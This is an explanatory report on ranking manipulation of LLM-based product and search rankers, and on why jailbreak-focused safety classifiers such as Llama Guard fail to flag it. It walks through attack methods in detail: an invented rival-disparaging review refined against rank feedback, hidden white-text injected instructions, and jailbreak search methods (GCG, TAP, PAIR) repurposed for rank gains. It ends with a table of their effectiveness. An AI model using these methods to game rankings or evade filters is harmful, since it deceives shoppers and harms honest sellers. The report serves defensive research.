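# Why Safety Classifiers Built to Catch Jailbreaks Miss Ranking Manipulation

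## Two attacks: getting harmful output and getting a higher rank

Ranking manipulation is writing or changing a text so that a large language model (LLM) ranks it higher than it deserves. Shops, search engines and chatbots now use LLMs to choose among competing products, web pages and services, based on text that the competitors wrote. Developers guard LLMs with safety classifiers, which are separate models that label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. They built these classifiers largely to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A manipulated product description is meant to raise a product's rank instead, and most of the difficulty in detecting it comes from that difference.

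Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, asked a language model to rank ten product listings for the query "PCV valve hose" (the hose carries gases from an engine's crankcase back to its air intake). The model ranked the Gates EMH151, the last listing in the input, tenth. It ranked the same product first when several paragraphs were added to the end of its description.

The extra paragraphs read like an enthusiastic customer review with headings. The narrator needs a hose that withstands heat and automotive fluids, claims to have "tested multiple hoses", and criticizes the rivals by name. The narrator says that a Toyota kit wore out sooner, a Dorman part "failed under pressure", and another hose kinked and choked the airflow. The review ends with tips on finding a good price and recommends the Gates hose as the best choice for anyone. A language model invented these experiences and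 wrote the review over three rounds of revision, using the hose's rank as feedback. Yet no sentence in the text is harmful in the way a content filter is built to detect. The text contains no dangerous instructions or abuse, and all of its advice is addressed to shoppers, with no commands to the ranking model.

The jump from tenth to first looks dramatic partly because of how the test was set up. CORE, the method that produced the review, comes from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that models left alone mostly keep candidates in the order they receive them. A product placed last therefore starts near the bottom almost by construction, though the review had to overcome that same tendency to move it up. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that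 a test with a fixed list of ten products measures only reordering. It doesn't show whether a shopper's search would have found the hose at all. The example does show that harmless text about an unchanged product can change where a model ranks it.

### What an LLM ranker reads

An LLM ranker is a language model that reads a query and several candidate texts and puts the candidates in order. Usually, a person types a query and an ordinary search engine retrieves a set of candidates, often about ten. Software then pastes the query, all the candidate texts, and an instruction to rank the candidates into one prompt, and the model writes out an ordered list.

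Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used such a prompt and printed a shortened version of it. The full prompt opens with an instruction to produce a numbered list of recommendations ranked on the user's request. It then lists ten invented coffee machines, one per line, each with a name, a description, a price, a customer rating and a few other fields, and ends with the user's request for an affordable coffee machine. The researchers ranked the products by where each name first appeared in the answer, and counted any product that the model left out as ranking below the whole list. The model generates the ranking as text and writes no separate score for each machine that could be inspected afterwards.

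*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rankers into four designs. A pointwise ranker scores each candidate alone, and a pairwise ranker compares two at a time. A setwise ranker repeatedly picks the best of a small group, and a listwise ranker, like the one in the coffee-machine example, orders the whole list at once. In every design except the pointwise one, a seller's text is in the same prompt as its rivals' texts, so a remark about a rival can be in the model's input when it compares them.

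Many systems also rank when nobody has asked for a ranking. A chatbot with web search answers a shopping question in prose, and *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) treats the order in which the answer mentions products as their rank. Such a system may also select pages before it writes the answer. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a smaller ranking model first picks a handful of the retrieved pages. The main model writes its answer from those, so a page that isn't picked has almost no chance of being cited.

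The model never examines the products themselves in any of these designs. It ranks them using the candidate texts and whatever it absorbed about brands in training. That training can matter a good deal, since Pfrommer and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on product names and rather little on the pages themselves. The candidate texts are therefore the obvious place to try to influence the ranking, and the people who write them gain from a high rank. The rest of this report calls one such text, for example a product description or a web page, a listing.

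The seller writes the listing on a shopping site, but the author of a page on the open web may be harder to identify. Companies now sell generative engine optimization (GEO), the editing of content so that AI search shows, cites or ranks it more prominently, by honest or dishonest means. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such business in China. They invented a company, paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles praising it, and then looked for other accounts that behaved like the ones that carried the articles. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms and an inferred 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer goods and services. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers.

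The researchers then put shopping questions to nine AI search systems from the United States and China. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which pages the network produced. The low figure includes only pages by known network accounts, while the high one includes every page that names the client, even genuine coverage. The questions also came from product categories the network targeted, so neither figure applies to AI search as a whole. Still, both are large enough to show that sellers know AI systems read their copy.

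### Three attacks defined

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training tells it to refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the primary user of the system. For example, someone who wants weapon instructions that the model would refuse to give might present the request as role-play or encode it until the model complies.

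In a prompt injection attack, a model reads data that contains a hidden instruction and follows it as if the user had given it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which users try to override a developer's instructions. In the indirect kind, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and no hard mechanism keeps the two apart (*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, 2026). In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) built a web page for a fictitious camera and hid a message on it in tiny white letters, telling the model to recommend only that camera and not to mention the message.

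Ranking manipulation is writing or changing a listing so that an LLM ranker places it higher than its merits for the query warrant. The camera page is both ranking manipulation and prompt injection, because the first is an aim and the second is a technique. The hose review had the same aim but didn't use prompt injection. Nestaas and colleagues recognized early that persuasive text alone can sway a model asked to recommend a camera, while the model still does what its user asked. According to Li and colleagues, a manipulated document need not contain a false statement, since it can succeed by presenting true content in a form that the model ranks higher.

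This matters more for detection than the overlap does. A hidden instruction diverts the model from its task, and a detector can look for that diversion. But a persuasive listing is part of the task's input, since choosing the best hose means weighing what the listings say about hoses. Yu and colleagues observe that honest text is meant to inform that same choice.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Ranking manipulation |
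|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The model's own user | A third party who expects a model to read the data | A seller or publisher, or a firm it pays |
| Text under the attacker's control | The prompt | A web page, e-mail or file | One listing among several |
| What counts as success | The model produces content it should refuse | The model carries out the planted instruction | The item ranks higher than it otherwise would |
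| Who is hurt | Mostly people outside the conversation, whom the content may endanger | Often the user | The buyer and the rival sellers |
| Where the harm is visible | In the output, and often in the prompt | In the data, as an order to the model; sometimes in the output | Only in a comparison with the rivals, or with the ranking before the change |

The bottom row matters most. If a jailbreak works, a reader can see that the reply contains a recipe for something dangerous. The hose attack produced a ranked list of ten hoses with a Gates hose at the top. Nothing in that list looks wrong, because some hose has to come first. Pfrommer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody looking at a recommendation can tell what the correct order would have been unless they also have the unmanipulated documents. They concluded that existing filters against harmful content, such as Meta's safety classifier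 Llama Guard, often would not work against ranking manipulation.

They noticed a second difference, which favours the attacker. Whether a jailbreak succeeded is a matter of opinion, and researchers often hire people or use another model to decide. A seller who wants a better rank only has to check where the listing appears. This gives the attacker an exact measure of success, while the platform has hardly any, because it sees only one version of the listing and has nothing to compare it with. Researchers can call the hose listing manipulated with confidence only because they wrote the fake review themselves and ran the query with and without it.

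Even the comparison is inconclusive, because the definition depends on a product's merits, which nobody can measure. Experiments avoid this problem by holding the product fixed and changing only the words, so any gain in rank must come from the words. But a seller who replaces a muddled description with a clear one gains rank in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation differ "in intent rather than mechanism", and a classifier has no access to intent.

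Ranking manipulation harms other sellers because a ranking has a fixed number of places. When the hose rose from tenth to first, the nine products above it each dropped one place, and the third fell out of the top three. In one test by Nestaas and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended two comparable cameras every time until an attack promoted one of them, after which it recommended the other less often. When several sellers attacked at once, every seller got fewer recommendations than if none had attacked. Each still had a reason to attack whatever the others did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Jailbreaks don't create this dilemma, because one person's jailbreak doesn't reduce what another person gets from theirs.

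### Why the two attacks get confused

Part of the confusion is over vocabulary. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Researchers who study ranking also mix up the terms, often by calling prompt injection jailbreaking. Yin and colleagues describe instructions planted in candidate documents as "jailbreak prompt attacks", although the planted text only asks the model to call one passage the most relevant, which is not a request a model would refuse. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) presents jailbreaking as a special form of prompt injection. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) defines prompt injection as malicious input that generates harmful outputs, a definition that fits its own attacks badly, since they only produce a wrong ranking. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* distinguishes the two more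 usefully by the attacker's objective, which is content that breaks policy in a jailbreak and control of the task in an injection.

People also confuse the two attacks, more understandably, because the first attacks on LLM rankers came out of jailbreak research. Kumar and Lakkaraju used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had published as a way to break through safety training. It starts from a meaningless string and automatically changes it piece by piece, using the model's internal calculations, until a chosen output becomes likely. Jailbreakers choose an output in which the model agrees to a forbidden request, while Kumar and Lakkaraju, who said openly that they were repurposing the method, chose one that listed a particular coffee machine first. The machine cost $199 and almost never appeared when a user asked for something affordable. With the optimized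 string, which was gibberish, in its listing, it became the top recommendation in most runs, as long as the products stayed in the same order in the prompt.

Pfrommer and colleagues followed in the same year with a different jailbreak method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model proposes many candidate texts, the system tests them, and the most successful become the starting point for the next round. The original version used another model to judge whether each reply was harmful enough to count. For ranking, the researchers replaced that judge with the product's average position. They also argued that jailbreak techniques would matter most in ranking, because anyone who wants harmful text can get it from a freely available model on rented hardware, whereas the existing industry for improving positions in ordinary search results was worth upwards of $80 billion. The first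 reason takes misuse rather lightly, but one can doubt it and still find the second persuasive.

Ranking attacks have continued to borrow from jailbreaking. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) manipulates recommendations with PAIR, another jailbreak method, in which one model refines prompts against a second. CORE, the source of the hose review, uses a similar loop of drafting a text, appending it, checking the resulting rank, and revising. But Jin and colleagues rightly distinguish their work from jailbreaking because it stays entirely within allowed content.

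Ranking manipulation borrowed a search method from jailbreaking. The method works for any goal that can be scored, and the goal determines what kind of text it produces. The 2024 coffee-machine string looked much like the garbled suffixes in jailbreak prompts, so a defence that caught one could reasonably be expected to catch the other. The hose review has the same origin, but it is fluent, on topic and polite, with no visible sign of where the method came from. The shared origin explains why people expected jailbreak defences to work on rankings, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

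### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Testing that expectation requires calculating two rates, because a detector can miss manipulated listings or wrongly flag honest ones. Recall is the share of manipulated texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest texts that it flags.

Choosing a threshold for a detector means trading recall against FPR. Suppose a detector scores nine listings between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicious. Four listings are manipulated and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are honest and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the platform flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four manipulated listings, so recall is 75%. It also flags the honest listing at 0.7, so the FPR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero, but the platform then misses the manipulated listing at 0.6 and recall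 drops to 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has four manipulated listings and five honest ones, which make 20 pairs. The manipulated listings at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five honest ones, the listing at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The manipulated listing therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

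None of the three numbers means much alone. In the example, the AUROC is 0.85, but a platform that tolerates no false accusations catches only half of the manipulation. A low FPR can still produce many false accusations if there are many honest texts. On a site with a million honest listings, an FPR of 1% means that ten thousand of them are wrongly flagged.

Recall and FPR also need to be read together because a useless detector can have a perfect score on either one. A detector that flags every listing has 100% recall but also a 100% FPR, while one that flags nothing has a 0% FPR but also 0% recall. Any detector whose recall equals its FPR is useless because it flags manipulated and honest listings equally often, so a flag doesn't change the odds that a listing is manipulated.

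## How a safety classifier reaches its verdict, and why it passes manipulated listings

A safety classifier compares a text with a list of harms and returns "safe" if nothing on the list applies. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is a well-documented example, and many later classifiers share its design. The hose review passes such a classifier because no stage, from the list of harms to the final verdict, involves rankings.

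### From a list of harms to a verdict

Building the classifier starts with a list of harm categories. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists six for the first version: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It also describes which texts are acceptable in each category and which are not. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card lists fourteen categories for the current version, most of them based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page lists 23 for a competing classifier.

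The next stage is labelling examples. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had one of Meta's models write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to provoke harmful output, labelled every prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and noted the category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. About half of the prompts were safe, and the largest unsafe group was criminal planning, with 3,915 prompts. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The labellers could judge the examples by reading them, because the harm in a request for help with arson is clear from its wording.

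The classifier receives a single block of text. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains an instruction to check for unsafe content, the list of categories, the conversation, and a description of the answer format. The instruction is to judge only the last message, which can come from the user or the AI model. To screen a listing, a platform would therefore paste it in as a user message. To screen the ranker's answer, it would paste in the ranking request followed by the ranked list.

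The classifier is itself a language model, and it writes its verdict as text. The first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the violated categories. Before writing the first word, it assigns a probability to each possible choice, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a harm score. If the hose review scores 0.02, the platform flags it only with a threshold of 0.02 or lower.

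The simplest rule is to accept whichever word is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 when the two probabilities add up to one. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) use this rule for a recent small classifier in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. A platform can lower the threshold to catch more unsafe texts, but Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *POLY-GUARD* that there is no clear evidence that such probabilities are calibrated. If they were, 30% of the texts scored 0.3 would be unsafe, for example.

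Llama Guard 4 makes mistakes even on the harms it was built to detect. On Meta's own English test set, it caught 69% of harmful model replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Better training could improve those figures without changing the verdict on the hose review, which doesn't contain any of the harms being tested.

### Defamation, fraud and the hose review

None of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories mentions rankings, reviews or advertising. The two that come closest to covering the hose review are defamation, because the review criticizes rival products, and non-violent crimes, because that category includes fraud.

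Meta defines defamation as a response that is "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". The review's invented complaint about a Dorman hose could reduce Dorman's sales, but neither the hose nor the company is a living person. The longer definition on Meta's prompt-format page is also limited to "a real, living person". False claims that disparage a product therefore fall outside the category.

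The defamation category could apply to other rankings. If a model ranked lawyers, for example, one lawyer's page might falsely claim that a named rival lost a client's savings. The text would then concern a living person, but the classifier would have to recognize the claim as false from the claim alone. Meta lists defamation among the categories that may need up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where accuracy on those categories matters.

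The category that includes fraud is a closer fit. It covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" non-violent crimes, such as fraud and scams. An invented customer review deceives shoppers and may well be illegal in some places. But the definition is aimed at text that helps or urges someone to commit a crime, such as instructions for running a scam, and the hose review doesn't do that. At most, the review is itself the means of deception, and a reader can't tell that from the text, because a mechanic who really had tried all of the hoses could have written the same sentences.

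A seller's request for a fake review would be easier to classify if it stated the plan, but it can be worded innocently enough to get through. Yu and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model with its own safety training, to write two attacks for each of their 720 queries, and it produced all 1,440.

Some of the remaining categories could flag a listing for reasons unrelated to its rank. For example, a food supplement's listing might contain medical advice, or counterfeit goods might infringe intellectual property. But a plain description of the supplement is as likely to contain medical advice as a manipulated one, so such a flag would reflect the product rather than the attempt to promote it. Apart from defamation, only the elections category explicitly requires a factual error in its definition, and it covers errors about matters such as when and where to vote.

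Checking the ranker's output doesn't help either, since a list of ten car parts violates no category in any order.

### What the classifier would need to know

Comparing what counts as success in a jailbreak and in ranking manipulation shows what information a safety classifier lacks for detecting manipulation. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, counts a jailbreak as successful if the model's response R meets a harmful objective G. A classifier that checks responses receives R, and its list of categories roughly describes the objectives that count as harmful. It therefore has the information it needs to identify a jailbreak, although it may still judge badly.

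For ranking manipulation, let rank(q, D, d) be the place that the ranker gives to listing d for query q when the rival listings are D. First place is 1, so a lower number is better. If the seller replaces d with an altered listing d′, the attack succeeds when

rank(q, D, d′) < rank(q, D, d).

A classifier that screens listings one at a time receives only the altered listing, d′. It does not receive the query, the competing listings or the ranking from before the change. Even if it did, it would have no category under which to report ranking manipulation.

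The missing category has a stronger effect because of how Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard. They wanted developers to be able to remove categories, so that a hunting site, for example, could allow talk of guns. For some training examples, they therefore deleted every category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught Llama Guard to pass text whose harm isn't on its list, even if it would otherwise recognize that harm, and ranking manipulation isn't on the list.

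Kang and colleagues show how much a classifier's verdict depends on its list of rules. They tested 19 safety classifiers on texts written to break specific rules taken from more than 150 policy documents. Three of the classifiers (Google's smaller ShieldGemma model, an OpenAI moderation service and a Microsoft one) caught none of the texts on financial misconduct, which included fraud and money laundering. Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of those texts, but less than 4% of the texts that violated rules drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Since the classifiers missed many texts that broke a written rule, a listing that breaks none is even more likely to pass.

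The query matters because the same text can be helpful for one search and misleading for another, yet the classifier gives it the same score for both. For example, a long passage on how a hose copes with extreme heat is useful to a shopper who asked about heat resistance, but distracts one who asked for the cheapest hose that fits a particular car.

Without the rivals' listings, the classifier can't check the comparisons either. Those listings might contradict the hose review's complaints, or at least show that one of the hoses doesn't fit the car in question. A platform could supply the query and the rivals' listings by screening the ranker's whole prompt instead of a single listing. But the classifier's instruction would still cover only the listed harms. And if the classifier flagged the prompt, the platform wouldn't know which of the ten listings triggered the flag.

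The effect on the ranking is the hardest information to supply, because it isn't in any text and the platform usually has no unaltered version of the listing for comparison.

All of this assumes that the listing reaches a filter. Meta describes two places to use Llama Guard, on the user's prompt and on the model's reply, and a web page that the model fetches for itself is neither. Oblakov and colleagues likewise state that their classifier offers no protection against a document that nobody shows to it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports tests of a released consumer assistant, using a sentence written to make it recommend the more expensive of two products. When the testers pasted the sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it and recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant found the sentence on a web page, it usually recommended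 the more expensive one. Four versions of the sentence succeeded in 7, 11, 12 and 12 of 12 trials, while a page without the sentence never changed the recommendation. The trials are few, and the product's internal filter may not resemble Llama Guard.

### Why a persuasive jailbreak is easier to catch

Persuasion alone doesn't get a text past a safety classifier. Many jailbreaks are persuasive, and classifiers catch a good share of them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, claiming to be a hospital toxicologist with a dying patient and only minutes to act. The prompt appeals to authority and urgency, as a pushy advertisement might, but it also has to convey the request somehow, or the model can't supply the instructions. That request for a chemical weapon remains even if the toxicologist and the patient are deleted. Apart from its persuasion, the hose review contains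 only a description of a hose, with no harmful request.

Oblakov and colleagues include this difference in their definition of jailbreaks, which "preserve malicious intent" while changing how the request is presented. The changes they list include persuasion, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The classifier's task is to detect the intent despite these changes.

Wang and colleagues describe jailbreaks that hide their goal by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts or scattering clues for the model to piece together. A classifier that reads only the prompt may miss these. But the attack fails unless the model produces the harmful content, so a second classifier could catch it in the reply, which isn't possible with ranking manipulation.

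Good training can even make a safety classifier less sensitive to the features that distinguish a manipulated listing. Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject where they could, so that a prompt about illegal drugs had a counterpart about pharmacology. They also applied the same disguises, such as swapped characters and odd capitalization, to both harmful and harmless text. The aim is to make the classifier's verdict depend on harm rather than on subject or presentation. This is sensible for catching jailbreaks, but a manipulated listing differs from the original only in its presentation.

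### Why a lower threshold does not help

Making the classifier stricter in response to missed attacks works only if manipulated listings tend to have at least slightly higher harm scores than honest ones. Based on the argument so far, they probably don't.

Let H be a listing's harm score, and suppose that the platform flags every listing with a score of at least t. If manipulated and honest listings have the same distribution of scores, recall and the FPR are equal:

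recall(t) = P(H ≥ t | manipulated) = P(H ≥ t | honest) = FPR(t).

This holds for every value of t. The same assumption gives an AUROC of 0.5, because in a random pair the manipulated listing is as likely to score lower as higher. Ties count as half, which matters because many harmless listings may have practically identical scores.

On a site with a million honest listings and 10,000 manipulated ones, a threshold that flags 0.2% of each group would catch 20 manipulated listings and wrongly flag 2,000 honest ones. Lowering the threshold to flag 5% of each group would catch 500 manipulated listings but wrongly flag 50,000 honest ones. In both cases, about 1% of the flagged listings would be manipulated, the same share as on the whole site, so the platform would do equally well by choosing listings to investigate at random.

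Mistaken flags can also help the attacker. If the platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking, wrongly flagging an honest rival raises the listings below it, including any manipulated ones.

On some harms, at least one released classifier flags texts almost at random. Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest model in Kang and colleagues' test, caught 45% of the financial misconduct violations (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 47%. If half of the test texts were harmless, these figures imply a false positive rate (FPR) of roughly 46%, so the model flagged harmful and harmless texts about equally often.

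The derivation's weak point is its assumption that manipulated and unmanipulated listings have the same distribution of scores. This is plausible when only the words change and the product stays fixed, as in most experiments, but it has to be checked by measuring the scores. Attacks on rivals might sound hostile enough to raise the score slightly. Sellers who manipulate rankings might also be more likely to sell fake medicines. A safety classifier would then flag more of their listings, but only because it detected the fake medicines, and it would still pass a manipulated listing for a hose.

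### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues compared detectors, including a safety classifier, on 1,152 attacks and 5,754 honest texts. Half of the attacks were reviews like the one for the hose. The other half were "reasoning" attacks, which add a step-by-step analysis that concludes in favour of the seller's product. The classifier caught 0.2% of the reasoning attacks and 0.3% of the review attacks, and it wrongly flagged 0.2% of the honest texts.

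The classifier flagged about one of the 576 reasoning attacks, two of the 576 review attacks and roughly a dozen honest texts. Three correct flags are too few to say whether the recall is higher than the false positive rate. This result matches the derivation's prediction. The attacked listings were much longer than the honest ones, with a median of 4,444 characters against 1,240, so the result isn't simply a sign that the two groups are hard to tell apart.

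The test has two limits. First, it covers only one threshold, because the researchers used the classifier's verdicts as given and report no AUROC for it. The claim that no threshold would work therefore rests on the derivation. Second, the classifier was gpt-4o-mini with a prompt in the style of Llama Guard, rather than Llama Guard itself. The same general model also wrote and ranked the listings. A model trained specifically for safety classification might give different scores, though it would use a similar list of harms.

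Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) ran the closest test of released classifiers in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. They collected 247 search questions with five web pages each and had a language model rewrite one page per question in two ways. One rewrite made the page clearer and more authoritative without changing any facts. The other also planted a false claim and supported it with devices such as invented experts, studies and testimonials. The researchers then split the pages into chunks and selected the twelve most relevant for each question. They removed any chunk that a safety classifier flagged, and a model wrote its answer from the rest.

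Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.83% of the chunks when the page with the false claim was present, and 0.65% when all the pages were in their original form. The figures for Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier, were 0.61% and 0.43%. When the page had the honest rewrite instead, both classifiers flagged a slightly smaller share of chunks than they did with the original pages. Without any defence, the false claims succeeded 55.7% of the time on average, counting a hedged answer as half a success. Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 52.5%. Granite Guardian reduced it to 54.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

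These low rates probably understate detection somewhat. The paper counts about 2,780 chunks in each condition, close to the total selected for all the questions, so most of the chunks apparently came from the four unaltered pages. If the altered pages supplied a fifth of the chunks, and all of Llama Guard 3's flags fell on them, its recall would be about 4%. Even this generous estimate would leave nearly all the planted text in place.

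Zheng and colleagues also argue that a safety filter can make answers worse by removing honest text that contradicts the false claim. With Granite Guardian in place, one of the three answering models gave worse answers to 74 questions and better ones to 57. But Granite Guardian flagged only about 17 chunks in that condition, so it can have changed the input for at most about 17 questions. Most of the changes must have another cause, such as random variation in the answers or scoring. The mechanism is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

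The more important caveat is that these attacks planted false claims in an answer and didn't try to raise a product's rank. The result is still relevant because the attacks, like the hose review, are fluent, on topic and free of anything listed in a harm taxonomy. A test of a released classifier on listings that demonstrably moved up a ranking would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

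### Giving the classifier a new rule

If the missing category is the only problem, a developer can easily add one for ranking manipulation. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to accept new categories, either from a description alone or with two to four examples of each. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes a Llama Guard prompt with an added category, "S15: Policy Violations", into which a developer can insert any policy. Other classifiers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the research model ShieldLM, are meant to apply rules that the developer writes.

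The new rule is hard to write. A classifier that is given only the listing cannot apply a rule against ranking higher than a product's merits warrant, because neither the rank nor the merits are in the text. The developer has to write the rule around something visible in the listing, such as attacks on named competitors or claims of personal testing. Any such rule will miss some manipulation and flag some honest listings, since honest sellers also compare products and quote their customers.

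If the rule is vague, the model has to decide what counts as a violation, and ordinary sales language looks innocent. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gives an example from tests of AI agents that shop on websites with "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. An agent with a guardrail against these patterns was choosing between two pairs of headphones. It noticed that one pair had a "Special Offer!" tag, took the tag as a sign of a good deal, and clicked on it. The agent had seen the tag that was meant to influence it but judged it harmless, as it would have been in many shops.

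Retraining a detector on labelled examples of manipulation works better than giving it a vague rule. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors, which differed mainly in what the researchers gave them to work with. They tested the detectors on attacks against recommendation systems that use language models. The attacks made small changes to product titles and business names. Some added typos or swapped words, turning a "full size" guitar into a "full waist" one, and others added praise.

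| What the detector was given | Amazon: recall | Amazon: FPR | Yelp: recall | Yelp: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with an instruction to find manipulated text | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| A language model with fixed written rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| A small model (RoBERTa) trained on labelled attacks | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent: rules revised after labelled mistakes, with similar labelled examples | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

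The detectors in the first, second and fourth rows used the same underlying language models, so the large differences between them come from the rules and the examples. This partly supports the objection, since a general model can become a useful detector when given the right information. But GuardAgent's information was unusually good. While learning, it received pairs of original and altered texts and then found out which was which. A shopping site has no such pairs for its sellers' listings. The attacks also left visible damage in many titles, such as typing errors, which a fluent review does not contain. GuardAgent did worse when the attacks only replaced words with synonyms.

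Zheng and colleagues address fluent text more directly. They trained a small detector, C-GEO Guard, on pages with planted false claims, honest rewrites of the same pages, and ordinary web text. The detector converts each chunk of text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then compares this list with the average for each of eight manipulation tactics, such as fake citations and fabricated reviews. If the chunk is similar enough to any average, the detector removes it. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 55.7% to 29.2%, while Llama Guard 3 had barely reduced it.

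C-GEO Guard has 184 million parameters, about one fortieth as many as Llama Guard 3, so size and general ability can't explain the difference. Its training data included 293 manipulated documents labeled as manipulated, along with honest rewrites as examples of what not to flag. Safety classifiers therefore miss manipulated listings more because of how their training data is labeled than because of their architecture.

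The label may be hard to get, and it may stop working. The researchers knew which pages were manipulated because their own language model had written them from a template. When they switched to an independently written template, the detector reduced successful attacks by 32% instead of 47%. They didn't test the detector against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it. The label covers invented support for a false claim, so it may not apply to a listing that rises in the ranking by arranging true facts persuasively.

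A classifier retrained in this way is a new detector, even if it keeps the old one's name and software. Its recall on jailbreaks is not evidence of its recall on listings, and it needs its own test of how often it flags honest sellers. Combining both jobs in one model may also reduce its performance. Kang and colleagues found that newer versions of a classifier covered more kinds of risk but sometimes became worse at detecting the common ones.

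New labels don't supply the missing context either. Suppose two sellers publish the same sentence, "In our tests this hose outlasted four leading brands." One ran the tests and the other made them up. A detector that receives only the sentence must give both sellers the same verdict, regardless of its training, so it either flags the honest seller or passes the dishonest one. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the listing, such as the test records or the seller's account history.

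## What kinds of harmless text move a model's ranking

The invented hose review is one of several kinds of harmless text that can raise a listing's rank. Researchers have also tried near-gibberish strings, rewrites in a more confident style, long lists of possible uses, and direct statements that a product is the top-rated one. The reported effects range from almost nothing to a jump from last place to first. Some of that variation comes from differences between the texts, and some from how each team ran its test.

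### A common yardstick

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on the same listings. The researchers took 83 lists of seven to ten items from five existing datasets, mostly of products, and made every item in turn the target of each attack, for 729 targets in all. The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which received one fixed prompt containing each item's name and description. Because LLM rankers favour some positions in the prompt, the researchers shuffled each list into ten random orders and used the target's median rank.

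They measured the effect of an attack with normalized rank gain:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of items in the list. A move from last place to first gives a gain of 1, no movement gives 0, and a fall gives a negative number. In a list of ten, a move from sixth place to fifth gives 1/9, or about 0.11. The researchers averaged the gains within each dataset and then gave the five datasets equal weight.

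| Text added or rewritten | Mean gain | Places gained in a list of ten | Targets newly moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional text found by repeated search (TAP) | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Rewrite with added citations | 0.098 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Rewrite with added statistics | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% |
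| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Summary for LLM readers placed at the top | 0.079 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Promotional text written in one attempt | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Optimized string: StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Optimized string: RAF | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Optimized string: STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% |

Even the strongest method moved the average target by less than two places. But TAP moved about a quarter of all targets up to first place, which is what a seller would care about most.

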